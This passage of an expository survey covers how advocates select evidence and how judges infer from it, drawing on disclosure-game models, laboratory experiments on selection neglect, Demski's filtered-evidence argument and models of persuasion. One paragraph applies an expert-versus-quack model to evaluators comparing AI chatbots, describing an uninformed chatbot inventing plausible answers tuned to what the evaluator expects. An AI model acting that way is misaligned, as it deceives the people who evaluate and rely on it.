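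A limit on how much each side can show may also defeat the argument. Suppose two opposed advocates see the same 50 balls from the red or yellow urn, and each can show three. About nine times in ten, one shows three As and the other shows three Ds, whichever urn the balls came from. The two displays cancel exactly, so even a sophisticated judge learns nothing. If each could show ten and the urn was yellow, the advocate for red would typically have only five As and would have to add five Bs. His opponent would show ten Ds, and even a naive judge would put the odds at about 600 to 1 in favour of yellow.

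### Believing a claim until someone refutes it

In the damages example, each litigant could prove everything. Lipman and Seppi (1992), in *Partial Provability in Communication Games*, showed that the judge can learn the truth in equilibrium even when the speakers can prove much less. In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (1995), they look for robust inference rules, which lead the judge to the whole truth even if she knows very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. If she knows only that their preferences conflict, surprisingly little proof is enough, because one of them will always want to correct a mistaken conclusion.

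Lipman illustrates this with two lawyers arguing over damages. Lawyer 1 wants a large award and has no evidence. Lawyer 2 wants a small award and can prove one true statement of the form "the damages are not d". This evidence is nearly useless on its own, since it rules out only one figure.

The lawyers speak in turn:

1. Lawyer 1 claims a figure.
2. Lawyer 2 presents her one piece of evidence and claims a figure of her own.
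3. The judge accepts lawyer 1's figure unless lawyer 2 has disproved it, in which case she accepts lawyer 2's.

Suppose the true damages are $40,000. If lawyer 1 claims $70,000, lawyer 2 disproves this, claims that the damages are zero, and wins. Claiming less than $40,000 is no better for lawyer 1, because lawyer 2 will either let the low figure stand or replace it with zero. Lawyer 1 therefore claims $40,000, which lawyer 2 cannot disprove, and the judge gets the right answer. She doesn't need to know the range of possible damages, or even which lawyer wants the larger award.

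The example requires that lawyer 2 be able to disprove any false claim. If the true value is t and the false claim is s, she must have something she can show that she could not show if s were true. If there were even one large figure she could not disprove, lawyer 1 would claim it. Lawyer 2 does not have to be able to show everything she knows at once, which is a stronger condition that economists call normality or full reports.

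The order of speaking also matters. If both lawyers spoke at the same time, lawyer 2 would have to guess which figure to disprove, and Lipman notes that the judge could no longer be sure of reaching the truth.

The rule also penalizes honest mistakes. If lawyer 1 mistakenly believes that the damages are $41,000, lawyer 2 can disprove that figure and the judge will award nothing. In practice a judge would probably want to treat a small error differently from a large exaggeration, but to do so she would need to know more about the case than the rule assumes.

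### A naive and biased jury

Litigants often have to pay to find evidence. Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, study a prejudiced jury that treats selected evidence as a random sample. The jury still reaches the decision that full information would support, as long as both litigants choose to produce evidence.

In a simple example, a coin lands heads with probability p, and the defendant should pay a share p of the amount at stake, S. Each litigant can flip the coin privately at a cost of c per flip. The plaintiff shows only heads and the defendant shows only tails, so a head costs the plaintiff c/p on average and a tail costs the defendant c/(1 − p).

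The jury behaves as if it had already seen some heads and tails before the trial. It adds the flips that the litigants show, making T in total, and sets the defendant's share x equal to the proportion of heads. One more head raises x by about (1 − x)/T, and one more tail lowers it by about x/T. Each litigant stops when another item would cost as much as it gains:

S(1 − x)/T = c/p
Sx/T = c/(1 − p)

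Dividing the second equation by the first gives

x/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p)

so x = p. The jury's initial bias has dropped out of the answer.

For example, let p be 0.6 and the stakes 1,000 times the cost of a flip. If the jury has no initial leaning, the plaintiff buys enough flips to show 144 heads and the defendant enough to show 96 tails, which makes 60% heads. If the jury starts as though it had seen 50 heads and 10 tails, the plaintiff shows 94 heads and the defendant 86 tails. Each litigant shows exactly as many fewer flips as the jury had already imagined in that litigant's favour, so the total, including the imagined flips, is again 144 heads and 96 tails.

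Posner (1999) explains this in *An Economic Approach to the Law of Evidence* by noting that the side with the stronger case can usually find favourable evidence with less effort. When the probability of heads, p, is 0.6, the plaintiff needs 1.67 flips on average to get a head, while the defendant needs 2.5 to get a tail.

If the stakes fall to 200 times the cost of a flip, the plaintiff has no reason to add to the jury's 50 imaginary heads. The defendant adds about three tails, and the jury settles on 0.79 instead of 0.6. Unequal costs distort the result even when both litigants produce evidence. If the plaintiff can flip the coin at half the defendant's cost, the odds x/(1 − x) double and the jury settles on 0.75.

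Competition also duplicates effort. Posner describes two litigants who each pay for another piece of evidence, and the two pieces cancel out. He thinks they would often agree to leave both out. He also thinks competition usually makes up for this duplication, because lawyers have stronger reasons than a salaried judge to search hard and to look for flaws in the other side's evidence.

### A judge who averages what she sees

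In *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, the advocates already have their evidence and the judge averages the results they show. An institution, such as a panel that publishes policy studies, decides in advance how much exposure to give each camp. It divides each camp's exposure among that camp's studies, and the share set aside for a withheld study goes unused.

Adding a result raises the average only if the result is above the current average. The camp that wants a high estimate therefore shows everything above the average and hides everything below it, and the other camp does the reverse. Both use the average their choices jointly produce as the cutoff. If both camps can see all the evidence, every equilibrium leads to the same average.

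Let r be the share of exposure that goes to the camp that wants a high estimate, and let X be the result of a randomly chosen study. With many studies on each side, the cutoff c satisfies

r × E[max(X − c, 0)] = (1 − r) × E[max(c − X, 0)]

The left side is the upward pull on the average, and the right side is the downward pull. With equal exposure, r is 1/2, so the two expectations must be equal. If both camps draw on the same kind of evidence, the expectations differ by E[X] − c, which must then be zero, so c is the true mean.

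Suppose each camp has 100 studies, of which 20 give a result of 9 and 80 give a result of 4, so the mean is 5. One camp shows only its 20 nines and the other shows only its 80 fours. The average of those 100 results is also 5, because although the camps have hidden 100 studies between them, the studies they show contain nines and fours in the original proportions.

The judge loses some precision. With normal noise and camps of equal size, the variance of her error is about 36% higher than if both camps disclosed everything, as if she had lost just over a quarter of the evidence. She also can't reconstruct what the camps withheld.

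Unequal exposure biases the average. If results are uniform between 0 and 1 and one camp has 80% of the exposure, the average moves from 0.50 to 0.67. The favoured camp shows only the top third of its results, while its opponent shows the bottom two thirds. An observer who counted how often each side chose to publish might conclude that the favoured camp was being silenced.

Equal exposure is also wrong if the camps draw on different kinds of evidence. Suppose both kinds are right on average, but results from the camp that wants a high estimate have twice the standard deviation. That camp has more extreme results to show, so equal exposure makes the average too high by about 0.38 of the other camp's standard deviation. The correct share of exposure for the noisier camp is one third. The institution has to know how the two kinds of evidence vary to set that share.

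### False balance and unequal pools

An editor who wants to be fair might show equal numbers of results from each side. In the example with nines and fours, this gives an average of 6.5 instead of 5, because fours are four times as common as nines. The same paper cites work by Mohseni and colleagues showing that journalists can mislead readers by balancing reports on either side of a fixed neutral point.

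Giving both camps equal exposure produces the same error if a camp can use a withheld study's space for another study. The camp with 20 nines fills its space with them, the other fills its space with fours, and the average is again 6.5. When results can take many values within a fixed range, each camp shows only its most extreme ones. The average then depends on the ends of the range and how exposure is divided, not on the truth. The judge's average squared error is at least as large as if she had ignored both camps and kept her prior estimate.

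Something similar happens when each side can report only one result. Suppose each result is the true value plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. One side reports its highest result, the other reports its lowest, and the judge takes the midpoint. If both sides choose from the same number of results, the exaggerations cancel on average. If the side reporting its highest result chooses from 100 and the other side chooses from 5, the highest of the 100 is on average 2.51 above the true value and the lowest of the 5 is on average 1.16 below it. The midpoint is therefore too high by about 0.67 on average.

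| Results available to the side that wants a high estimate | Results available to its opponent | Average error of the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 1.04 |

A judge who knew the size of each advocate's pool of evidence and the distribution of the noise could subtract the error. Without that information, she can't tell whether one side looks stronger because its case is better or because its advocate had more evidence to choose from.

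Letting both sides show as many studies as they like doesn't remove the bias if the judge weights every study equally. If both sides have many studies but one has twenty times as many, the average settles about 1.16 standard deviations from the truth. Giving both sides the same total space prevents this, because the side with more studies must give each one less space.

### When a second advocate reduces disclosure

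In the cases so far, a second advocate helps by revealing what the first hides. Neither advocate can do this for the other if they hold different evidence. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) studies advocates who each may or may not have a piece of evidence of their own. If disclosure costs nothing, each advocate discloses exactly what he would if he were alone, so the judge gains the second advocate's evidence but the first becomes no more candid.

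If disclosure is costly, each advocate discloses less when he expects the other to disclose more. He weighs the cost of disclosing against the harm of staying silent, and the other's disclosures may undo some of that harm.

The earlier example of a manager selling a firm shows how much this can matter. The firm's value is uniform between 0 and 1, and proving it costs 0.1. If he is the only source, the manager stays silent when the value is below 0.2. Suppose instead that another source will reveal the true value half the time, and that the manager must decide whether to disclose before he knows if it will. Paying for proof helps him only if the other source reveals nothing, so he stays silent when the value is below 0.4. The extra source makes the buyer's average squared error four times as large, although it is small in both cases.

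Kartik and colleagues show that a judge can be worse off hearing two advocates than one, even if the two have opposing interests. With two advocates, she can also be worse off when disclosure becomes easier or an advocate becomes more likely to have evidence, though both changes would help her if she faced only one advocate.

The effect reverses when hiding evidence costs more than disclosing it. An advocate who expects the other advocate to expose the truth gains less from hiding it, so he discloses more, and an additional advocate always helps the judge. Penalties can make hiding evidence more expensive than disclosing it. In January 2015, for example, the US road safety regulator fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims.

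Advocates may also be able to misstate facts, though larger misstatements hurt them more. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) compares one such advocate with two opposed ones, and finds that a judge who is sceptical enough can do better with one advocate than with two.

Suppose a project deserves approval if its quality is above 0, qualities are spread evenly around 0, and an advocate who wants approval can exaggerate quality by up to 2. If the judge approves projects with a reported quality of at least 1, the advocate reports 1 for every project between −1 and 1, and half of those projects are bad. If she requires a report of at least 2, only projects with a quality above 0 can reach it, and all her decisions are right. Hearing an opposing advocate as well could not improve her decisions, and he might add his own distortions.

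However, the judge may not reach this favourable equilibrium. When Sanesi and Vaccari apply the same equilibrium selection criterion to one advocate and to two, the judge does better with two if they have symmetrical interests and misreporting costs. She also does better if the added advocate's misreporting costs are high enough, because he then restrains the other without distorting much himself.

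The possibility of misreporting also weakens an earlier argument for adversarial trials. Shin found in 1998 that a decision maker always learns more from hearing two opposed parties than from her own investigation. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) finds that she can learn more from her own investigation if the parties can misrepresent the facts at a cost to themselves.

### Choosing between two accounts

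Even when all the evidence is public, the judge may have to choose between rival explanations of it. *Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) models a trial in which each side proposes an explanation and the judge picks one. If the judge can always tell which explanation makes the evidence more probable, both sides propose the best one, because any exaggeration would lose to a slightly more plausible explanation.

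If the court makes mistakes, exaggeration can pay. Let L₁ and L₂ be the probability of the evidence under each side's explanation. The probability that side 1 wins is

L₁^λ / (L₁^λ + L₂^λ)

where λ measures how well the court can tell the explanations apart. If side 1's explanation makes the evidence four times as probable, it wins 50% of the time when λ is 0, 80% when λ is 1 and 98% when λ is 3. Each side accepts a lower chance of winning in return for a better outcome if it does win. They don't always exaggerate by the same amount, and when they differ, the court's decisions favour the side with the more extreme and less likely explanation. This bias disappears as the court becomes more discerning or the amount of evidence grows.

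Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, consider a judge who hears from an expert and a quack and doesn't know which is which. The expert knows the answer, which is equally likely to be any number from −1 to 1, and the quack knows nothing about it. Neither can prove anything, and each only wants the judge to choose him. The judge has a rough idea of the answer, with an error equally likely to be any number from −e to e.

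In the best equilibrium for the judge, the expert tells the truth and the quack draws his answer at random from the same distribution as the true answers. If only one answer is within e of the judge's own estimate, she knows it came from the expert. If both are, she can't tell them apart, and she tends to choose the more extreme one.

Answers near the middle of the range are more likely to fit the judge's estimate, so if she tossed a coin whenever both answers fitted, the quack would always give a moderate answer. She instead favours extreme answers just enough to offset that advantage. All answers are then equally good for the quack, and the expert does best by telling the truth.

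The judge chooses the quack with probability (e − e²/3)/2:

| Largest possible error in the judge's own estimate | She chooses the quack | She learns the answer for certain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 58% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |

Hörner and Onuchic prove that a more elaborate debate between the two speakers could not help her identify the expert more often. Their proof assumes she has to choose one of them. If she could commit to a rule that allowed her to reject both, she could always find out which speaker was the expert, because both of them know.

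The model's main application is to evaluators who compare answers from two AI chatbots, only one of which has access to the information it needs. The model predicts that comparison alone can reward the informed chatbot for telling the truth, while the other invents plausible answers. If the evaluator already thinks one chatbot is better informed, or finds some answers more plausible to begin with, the uninformed chatbot can shift towards inventing safer answers that fit what the evaluator expects.

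## How people judge selected evidence

The judges in most of these models either correct perfectly for selection or ignore it completely. In experiments, people on average discount selected evidence, but not enough.

### The urn game with real players

In 2023, Farina and colleagues had 414 students at Columbia and New York University play the game with the red and yellow urns. Each student played either the advocate or the judge for 30 rounds, with a new randomly chosen partner each round. The advocate's capacity, the most balls they could show, was either one or three. The pool held either as many balls as the capacity, or 10, or 50. This made six versions, and each student played only one. Everyone knew the pool size and the capacity.

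As before, the advocate earned more from a higher estimate, and the judge did better with a more accurate one. After every round, both players saw the colour of the urn and every ball the advocate had drawn. Farina and colleagues analysed only the last 15 rounds, so that the players had time to learn first.

When there was no room for selection, advocates hid about a third of their balls. When they had 10 or 50 balls to choose from, they used 95% to 100% of their capacity and mostly showed their best balls. In the last 15 rounds, 24% of advocates followed the predicted strategy every time, and 56% followed it at least 80% of the time. But advocates selected less aggressively than the theory predicts, even with 50 balls.

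### Advocates who avoid misleading the judge

Part of the shortfall came from a minority whom Farina and colleagues call "deception averse". These advocates showed their best balls when the urn was red, but often showed their worst when it was yellow. The rules prevented them from lying, but they also seemed unwilling to mislead the judge with true evidence. In the version with three balls from a pool of 50, they made up 17% of advocates and earned about 17 cents a round less than those who played roughly as predicted. With three from a pool of 10, they made up 9% and earned about 34 cents a round less.

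Even a small minority like this can make messages much more informative. Suppose one advocate in six refuses to show an A from a yellow urn, and the rest always show an A from their pool of 50. If an advocate shows any other ball, the urn is almost certainly yellow, and an A raises the probability of red to 1/(1 + 5/6), or about 0.55. Informativeness is about 0.30, compared with 0.05 if everyone selects as well as they can.

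The next table compares the predicted informativeness with what a perfect judge could have learned from the students' messages and what the real judges learned. The predictions differ slightly from the earlier ones because Farina and colleagues calculated them for the balls the students actually drew.

| Balls the advocate can show | Pool | Predicted | Perfect judge | Real judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
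| 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

With a pool of 50, the messages contained much more information than predicted, but the judges missed a lot of it. Overestimating red by the same amount every time cannot explain this, because a judge who did so would have the same correlation with the truth as a perfect judge. The judges also responded inconsistently, or misjudged how much better one message was than another.

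### Judges correct too little

When the advocate could show only one ball and showed an A, the judges' average estimate was 0.82 with a pool of one ball and 0.64 with a pool of 50. They understood that an A is weaker evidence when the advocate has more balls to choose from.

Farina and colleagues tested whether the judges adjusted enough for pool size by comparing equally favourable messages from different pools. They measured how much lower the judges' estimates were with a larger pool, and how much lower they should have been given how often each message really came from a red urn. This benchmark reflects how the advocates actually behaved, including those who were averse to deception.

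| Balls the advocate can show | Change in pool | Actual drop in estimate | Best drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | From 1 to 10 | 19 points | 29 points |
| 1 | From 1 to 50 | 17 points | 26 points |
| 3 | From 3 to 10 | 25 points | 31 points |
| 3 | From 3 to 50 | 28 points | 43 points |

The judges made about two thirds of the necessary correction in three of these comparisons and four fifths in the fourth. For a single A from a pool of 50, the best estimate based on the fitted results was about 0.55. The judges' estimate of 0.64 was too high, but a judge who trusted the theory and answered 0.50 would have been slightly too sceptical of these advocates.

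Farina and colleagues also compared errors about selected evidence with errors about hidden evidence. When the pool was no larger than the capacity and the advocate showed nothing, judges overestimated the probability of red by 10 points if the capacity was one and 15 if it was three. When the advocate filled the capacity from a larger pool, judges overestimated it by 5 to 12 points. The errors were of similar size, but selection caused more error overall because it happened in almost every round with a larger pool, while judges in the versions without selection met hidden evidence only about a third of the time.

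Messages showing the best three of ten balls are a partial exception. Judges overestimated red by about 5 points on average, no more than when the advocate had only three balls. But messages from the larger pool were more favourable, and judges made smaller errors on favourable messages. Among equally favourable messages, the error was about 6 points larger with the pool of ten.

### Trusting silence too much

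In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) studied silence in a simpler game. Advocates disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable, and many judges were not sceptical enough when an advocate disclosed nothing.

They also asked the players about their beliefs. The judges' actions matched their stated beliefs, so they seem to have been lenient because they misread silence. Advocates predicted the judges' actions accurately on average, and their predictions were strongly related to how much they withheld. This helps explain why unravelling stops. Unravelling requires advocates to lose by staying silent, and these advocates correctly expected that they often wouldn't.

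Farina and colleagues suggest that a single cause could explain both kinds of error. If some judges take messages at face value and learn nothing from silence, while the rest reason correctly, judges will on average trust both selected evidence and silence too much. Their simple model with a fixed share of naive judges reproduces the main pattern of errors across the six versions.

### Why forcing disclosure barely helps

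A regulator could require the advocate to show exactly K items. This would change almost nothing when the pool is large, because advocates already show as many items as they can, and they would still choose which ones.

When the pool equals the capacity, the rule prevents advocates from hiding bad balls. But it also prevents deception-averse advocates from withholding a good ball when the urn is yellow, which was informative. Farina and colleagues estimate that the rule would slightly reduce what a perfect judge could learn, by 0.02 with one ball and 0.04 with three.

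Real judges might still gain from the rule because they interpret unselected evidence better than they interpret silence. In a simulation of the one-ball version, the rule left informativeness at 0.32 if judges responded to each message as before. Informativeness rose to 0.34 if the rule also made their responses correct on average.

A larger capacity should help more, as when a recruiter asks for two letters of recommendation instead of one. With a pool of ten, raising the capacity from one ball to three increased informativeness for the real judges from 0.26 to 0.62. With a pool of 50, the same change lowered it from 0.23 to 0.15, although the difference was not statistically significant. A judge learns little from two extra balls if the advocate can easily find As for those places too.

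### Evidence that never comes to mind

The urn game is hard, and a judge might fail at it even if she knew exactly what to worry about. Enke (2020) simplified the problem in *What You See Is All There Is* to find out why people neglect selection.

The participants at a laboratory in Bonn estimated the average of six numbers. A computer had drawn each number at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. A participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed every remaining number on the same side of 100 as the guess, adding others if there were fewer than three. The participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

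In one task, the first number was 150 and most people guessed "above". The computer then showed 110, 150 and 110. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so each was 70 on average, and the best estimate was

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110

Someone who averaged the visible numbers would say 130. The mean answer was 119. In a control group, the computer filled each gap with a 70 if the missing number was below 100 and a 130 if it was above. This gave participants the same information without requiring them to think about what was missing, and their mean answer was 110.

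Enke measured neglect on a scale where 0 is the correct answer and 1 is the average of the visible numbers. Mean neglect over eight tasks was 0.49. About half the participants answered consistently enough for Enke to identify a stable method, and 87% of these either corrected fully or did not correct at all. Farina and colleagues' judges made two thirds of the correction on average, perhaps because many of them likewise corrected fully and others hardly at all.

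### Failing to notice and failing to calculate

A participant who answers 130 may never have thought about the missing numbers, or may have thought about them but not known how to account for them. Several of Enke's results support the first explanation.

Almost 80% of participants could correctly say what the average would be if all the numbers were above 100, or all below, so they could do the main calculation that the correction needed. In another version, Enke removed the selection. Participants saw four of eight numbers, chosen at random, and knew that the other four would average 100. If the visible numbers averaged 120, the best estimate of the overall average was 110. Many people still ignored the missing numbers and gave the average of those they could see, and the pattern of neglect was statistically indistinguishable from the original.

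Enke also made the visible numbers harder to work with while keeping the correction equally easy. In both versions, participants who had guessed "above" could infer that every missing number was 70. In the simple version, all the visible high numbers were 130, while in the complex one they were numbers like 104, 128 and 148. Neglect was 0.2 to 0.3 lower in the simple version. Awkward arithmetic with the visible numbers seems to have distracted people from the missing ones.

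The most direct test added an on-screen hint to pay attention to the numbers the computer had not shown. The hint reduced mean neglect from 0.50 to 0.30 and median neglect from 0.50 to 0.10. It did not explain how to correct for the missing numbers, so many people must have been able to do so once reminded, though the remaining neglect suggests that others could not.

But a warning may not be enough when the judge doesn't know the selection rule. In *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022) gave undergraduates an urn that was equally likely to contain 10%, 40% or 60% red balls. In each of ten rounds, a computer drew five balls and showed every red one, but each blue one only 10% of the time. The participants then guessed the share of red balls.

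If 60% of the balls are red, about 94% of the visible ones will be. Even if only 10% are red, about 53% of the visible ones will be. Someone who saw enough balls and took them at face value would therefore tend to guess 60%, whatever was in the urn.

| What participants knew | Share of guesses that were "60% red" |
|---|---|
| The exact selection rule | 31% |
| That some draws were hidden, but not which | 53% |
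| Nothing about hidden draws | 57% |

The correct share was about 33%. People who knew the rule showed no sign of neglect, while a warning without the rule made little difference. Each group took part in a single session of 62 people, so differences between sessions could explain some of the gap, though the gap is large.

People who didn't know the rule were just as confident as those who did, and all three groups became more confident over the ten rounds. Yet many were seeing samples that were almost entirely red, from an urn they knew was at most 60% red. Having studied statistics didn't help. Participants who scored as more reflective on a standard test took the visible balls at face value more consistently, so they were more likely to overestimate the share of red balls.

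López-Pérez and colleagues suggest that people may notice the problem but ignore it to keep the task simple, because they can't work with an unknown rule. Enke's participants knew the rule, and many still neglected it. The results may differ because the correction was easier in the urn task, where every red ball was visible and someone who knew the rule could count them and divide by the number of draws. Enke's participants had to work out how many numbers were missing, estimate each one and include the estimates in the average.

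A judge has to remember the missing evidence, know or infer how the advocate selected, and calculate the effect of that selection. A prompt helps with remembering, which is enough if the other two steps are easy. Farina and colleagues' judges had to do all three. They knew the pool size and the advocate's incentives, but had to infer the selection rule and then work out how often each urn would produce the message.

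### Does feedback help?

Enke gave one group six practice tasks. After each round, he reminded them of their estimates and told them the true averages and what they would have earned. The group showed no less neglect afterwards than people who had no practice. In an earlier version of the experiment, participants saw different estimates that other people had made from the same information, and mostly kept their own.

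Other results are more encouraging. Jin and colleagues found that players were not sceptical enough about silence when they did not get repeated feedback. In many versions of Farina and colleagues' game, judges became more sceptical as the rounds went on, but in most versions they were still too optimistic at the end.

The difference may be due to what the feedback revealed. Enke's participants learned only that their estimate was wrong, which could have been due to bad luck. Farina and colleagues' judges saw every ball that the advocate had left out. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of feedback directly, so this explanation is a guess.

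### When weak evidence lowers belief

A weak argument can also backfire, which is surprising if people trust advocates too much. Barnett and colleagues tested this with the stick game described earlier, in which a contestant shows a judge one of five hidden sticks to persuade them that the sticks' average length is above or below five inches. They recruited 804 people online from the US, the UK and Canada, and analysed the 723 who completed the task and passed attention checks.

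The participants looked at an example set of sticks and predicted which one each contestant would show. Then they acted as the judge, saw a single stick and gave their belief on a slider from 0 to 100, where 50 was neutral. Two thirds had expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When these people saw a stick that only slightly favoured the contestant, such as a six-inch stick from someone arguing for "longer", their average belief in the contestant's claim fell to 35. The other third had expected weaker evidence, and their average stayed at 50.

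These people were right to be sceptical, but probably not nearly sceptical enough. Suppose each stick is equally likely to be any length from one to nine inches, and the contestant always shows the longest. If that is six inches, the other four are all shorter, and the chance that the average length is above five inches is only about 4%. If the contestant had picked the six-inch stick at random, the chance would be 58%. Their average response of 35 is roughly midway between this naive answer and the correct one. The slider may not measure probability exactly, but the gap between 35 and 4 is too large for that to matter much.

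Judges in the urn experiment also adjusted for selection, but not by enough. Farina and colleagues' fitted results imply that judges who saw a single B put the probability of red at about 0.65 with a pool of one and 0.46 with a pool of ten. With the larger pool, they correctly treated a ball that had favoured red as evidence against it, but only slight evidence, whereas the best estimate was about 0.32. These figures are approximate because they come from fitting straight lines to all the messages.

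Barnett and colleagues' procedure may also have made people more sceptical. Before judging any evidence, everyone had to think about what a contestant would show, which could work like Enke's hint. Barnett and colleagues say they are not claiming that people reason this way spontaneously.

They also measured people's expectations instead of changing them, so participants who expected weaker evidence might have differed in some other way, such as paying less attention. The attention checks should have limited this. A model in which expectations determine how people interpret the evidence fitted the data best, but its lead over the next-best model was small compared with the uncertainty in the scores.

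### What students and urns leave untested

Most participants in these experiments had no professional experience with advocates. A magistrate or a drug regulator may have learned to ask what evidence has been left out. The results for people who had studied statistics suggest that technical training alone might not be enough, but they provide little evidence about the effect of years of practice with partisan sources.

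Some parts of the problem are also easier in the laboratory. Farina and colleagues told judges how many balls the advocate held, so that mistakes about this number could not explain the results. A newspaper reader doesn't know how many stories the editor rejected, and might not think to ask. Judges in the laboratory knew exactly how strongly each ball favoured red, while a juror has to decide how strong a witness's testimony is before she can ask whether the prosecutor should have had stronger evidence.

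These judges also had no prior opinions about urns or sticks. Someone who already supports the advocate's conclusion might correct less for selection, and an opponent might correct too much. Neither tendency would show up in these games.

Deception aversion is also hard to extrapolate beyond the laboratory. Students gave up a few cents a round to avoid misleading a stranger. A company's employees could have far more to lose by disclosing a bad result, and a defence lawyer may feel obliged to present the most favourable case. If fewer advocates avoid misleading others outside the laboratory, a judge who trusts an A as much as these students did will make a larger error than they did.

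In all the games with an advocate, the judges could also tell which side the advocate was on. Barnett and colleagues point out that someone with a hidden agenda might avoid their strongest evidence to seem neutral. A judge who has learned to distrust weak arguments from open partisans could then trust a moderate argument from such a person too much.

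## Judges weaker than the advocates

A judge may know exactly how an advocate selects evidence and still be unable to work out what the selection implies. She may also see all the evidence and not know how to interpret it. An advocate who reasons better than she does, or knows the subject better, can exploit both weaknesses.

### When no computer could work out the right update

According to LessWrong's *Filtered Evidence* page, filtered evidence can still be useful if the judge considers it carefully. In one of the essays collected there, *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), Abram Demski argues that considering it carefully enough can be beyond any computer.

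Demski imagines a listener who hears a speaker make one statement after another. Like the judge with the urns, she updates on the fact that the speaker made each statement, not only on the statement itself. Demski considers four modest assumptions about her:

- A computer program could work out the probability she gives to any statement.
- She gives some probability to every list of statements that a program could produce.
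- She believes the speaker is honest. The speaker may leave things out, but says only what is true.
- The probabilities she gives to a statement and its negation never add up to more than 1.

Demski's informal proof that no listener can satisfy all four goes as follows:

1. One possible speaker slowly recites the theorems of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A program can produce this list, so the listener gives this possibility some probability.
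2. If the speaker really is doing this, the listener's predictions keep coming true, and her confidence in this explanation can rise above 50%.
3. She then expects, with more than 50% probability, that the speaker will eventually state any given theorem. Because she thinks the speaker is honest, she has to give every theorem a probability above 50%, including those that nobody has proved yet.
4. She has to give the negation of every theorem less than 50%.
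5. A program that computed her beliefs could therefore separate the theorems from the statements that the axioms refute. Logicians have proved that no program can do this.

The listener in this argument may easily predict which theorem the speaker will state next and still be unable to work out everything the speaker will eventually say. In the comments on the essay, one reader concluded that nobody can have a perfect model of the speaker. Demski disagreed, because the assumptions allow the listener to have such a model among her hypotheses. The reader then suggested that the listener cannot update perfectly, because knowing why the speaker said something might require knowing everything the speaker will say in future.

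The argument assumes a perfectly honest speaker, and real speakers are not perfectly honest. Demski replies that the listener only has to consider perfect honesty possible, because no program can then compute her beliefs conditional on the speaker being honest. The argument does not apply to a listener who thinks that every observation might be mistaken, and Demski admits to having no strong reply to this. With simpler speakers, the right probabilities may be computable but take too long to find in practice.

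Demski concludes that a listener with limited computing power needs partial hypotheses, which predict some things and leave others open. The argument rules out a perfectly consistent set of beliefs, but it doesn't show that a good approximation would serve a judge badly. It is mainly a problem for anyone who thinks a judge can always follow the instruction "update on the fact that the advocate said it".

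### When the advocate supplies the interpretation

An advocate can also mislead a judge who has seen all the evidence, by telling her what it means. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) study a judge who has a default explanation and cannot come up with others. An advocate offers her another, and she adopts whichever makes the evidence more probable given what she already believed.

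In their example, an investor is considering an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. By default, the investor assumes that all the companies had the same chance of success, θ, and that θ was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The next company then has a 4/7 (57%) chance of success. The entrepreneur says that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies matter. Under that assumption, the chance is 4/5 (80%).

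The investor compares how well the two explanations fit the record:

Default: ∫₀¹ (1 − θ)² θ³ dθ = 1/60, or 1.7%
Entrepreneur's: ∫₀¹ (1 − θ)² dθ × ∫₀¹ θ³ dθ = 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, or 8.3%

The entrepreneur's explanation fits five times as well, so she adopts it, even though the default is true in this example. Her mistake is ignoring that he chose the moment of change after seeing the results. He selected the best of several explanations, much as other advocates select the best of several balls.

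A judge who allowed for this would consider all four moments at which the change could have happened. If she initially thought there was a one in ten chance of any change, with each moment equally likely, she would put the next company's chance of success at 61%. A longer record would give the entrepreneur more moments to choose from, so more data doesn't necessarily protect the judge.

An advocate can achieve only a limited amount this way. Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe a broker who wants a client to invest in a fund. The client thinks that 20% of funds are good, and that 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones had high returns last year. This fund had high returns. Under the client's own explanation, high returns had a probability of 35%, and the fund now has a 43% chance of being good. The client will invest only if that chance reaches 50%.

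If the broker says that only good funds ever get high returns, the client rejects this, because it would mean there was only a 20% chance of seeing such returns. To be believed, the broker needs an explanation that makes them at least 35% likely. The most favourable one is that good funds always get high returns and bad ones do so 18.75% of the time. The probability that the fund is good is then 20/35, or 57%, and the client invests. In general,

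P(H | data), under the advocate's explanation ≤ P(H) / P(data), under the judge's default

So a judge is easiest to persuade when her own explanation makes the data surprising.

Competition between advocates can help a naive judge when the dispute is about what to disclose, but it can fail here. Suppose a rival tells the client that every fund had high returns last year. This fits the data perfectly and implies that the returns are no evidence about the fund, so the client goes back to 20%, when the correct answer was 43%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that competition tends to neutralise the data in this way, because the explanations that fit best make the data unsurprising, and people don't change their minds in response to unsurprising data.

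Even an honest adviser may have to exaggerate. If she says that good funds always get high returns and bad ones get them a third of the time, the client still ends up thinking the fund has a 43% chance of being good. But her explanation now makes the data 47% likely instead of 35%, so it is harder for a rival to find one that fits better.

These results depend on a judge who doesn't ask how many explanations the advocate tried. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also consider judges who demand a better fit from biased advocates or who average the explanations they hear. Their main conclusions still hold.

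### Refusing to be persuaded

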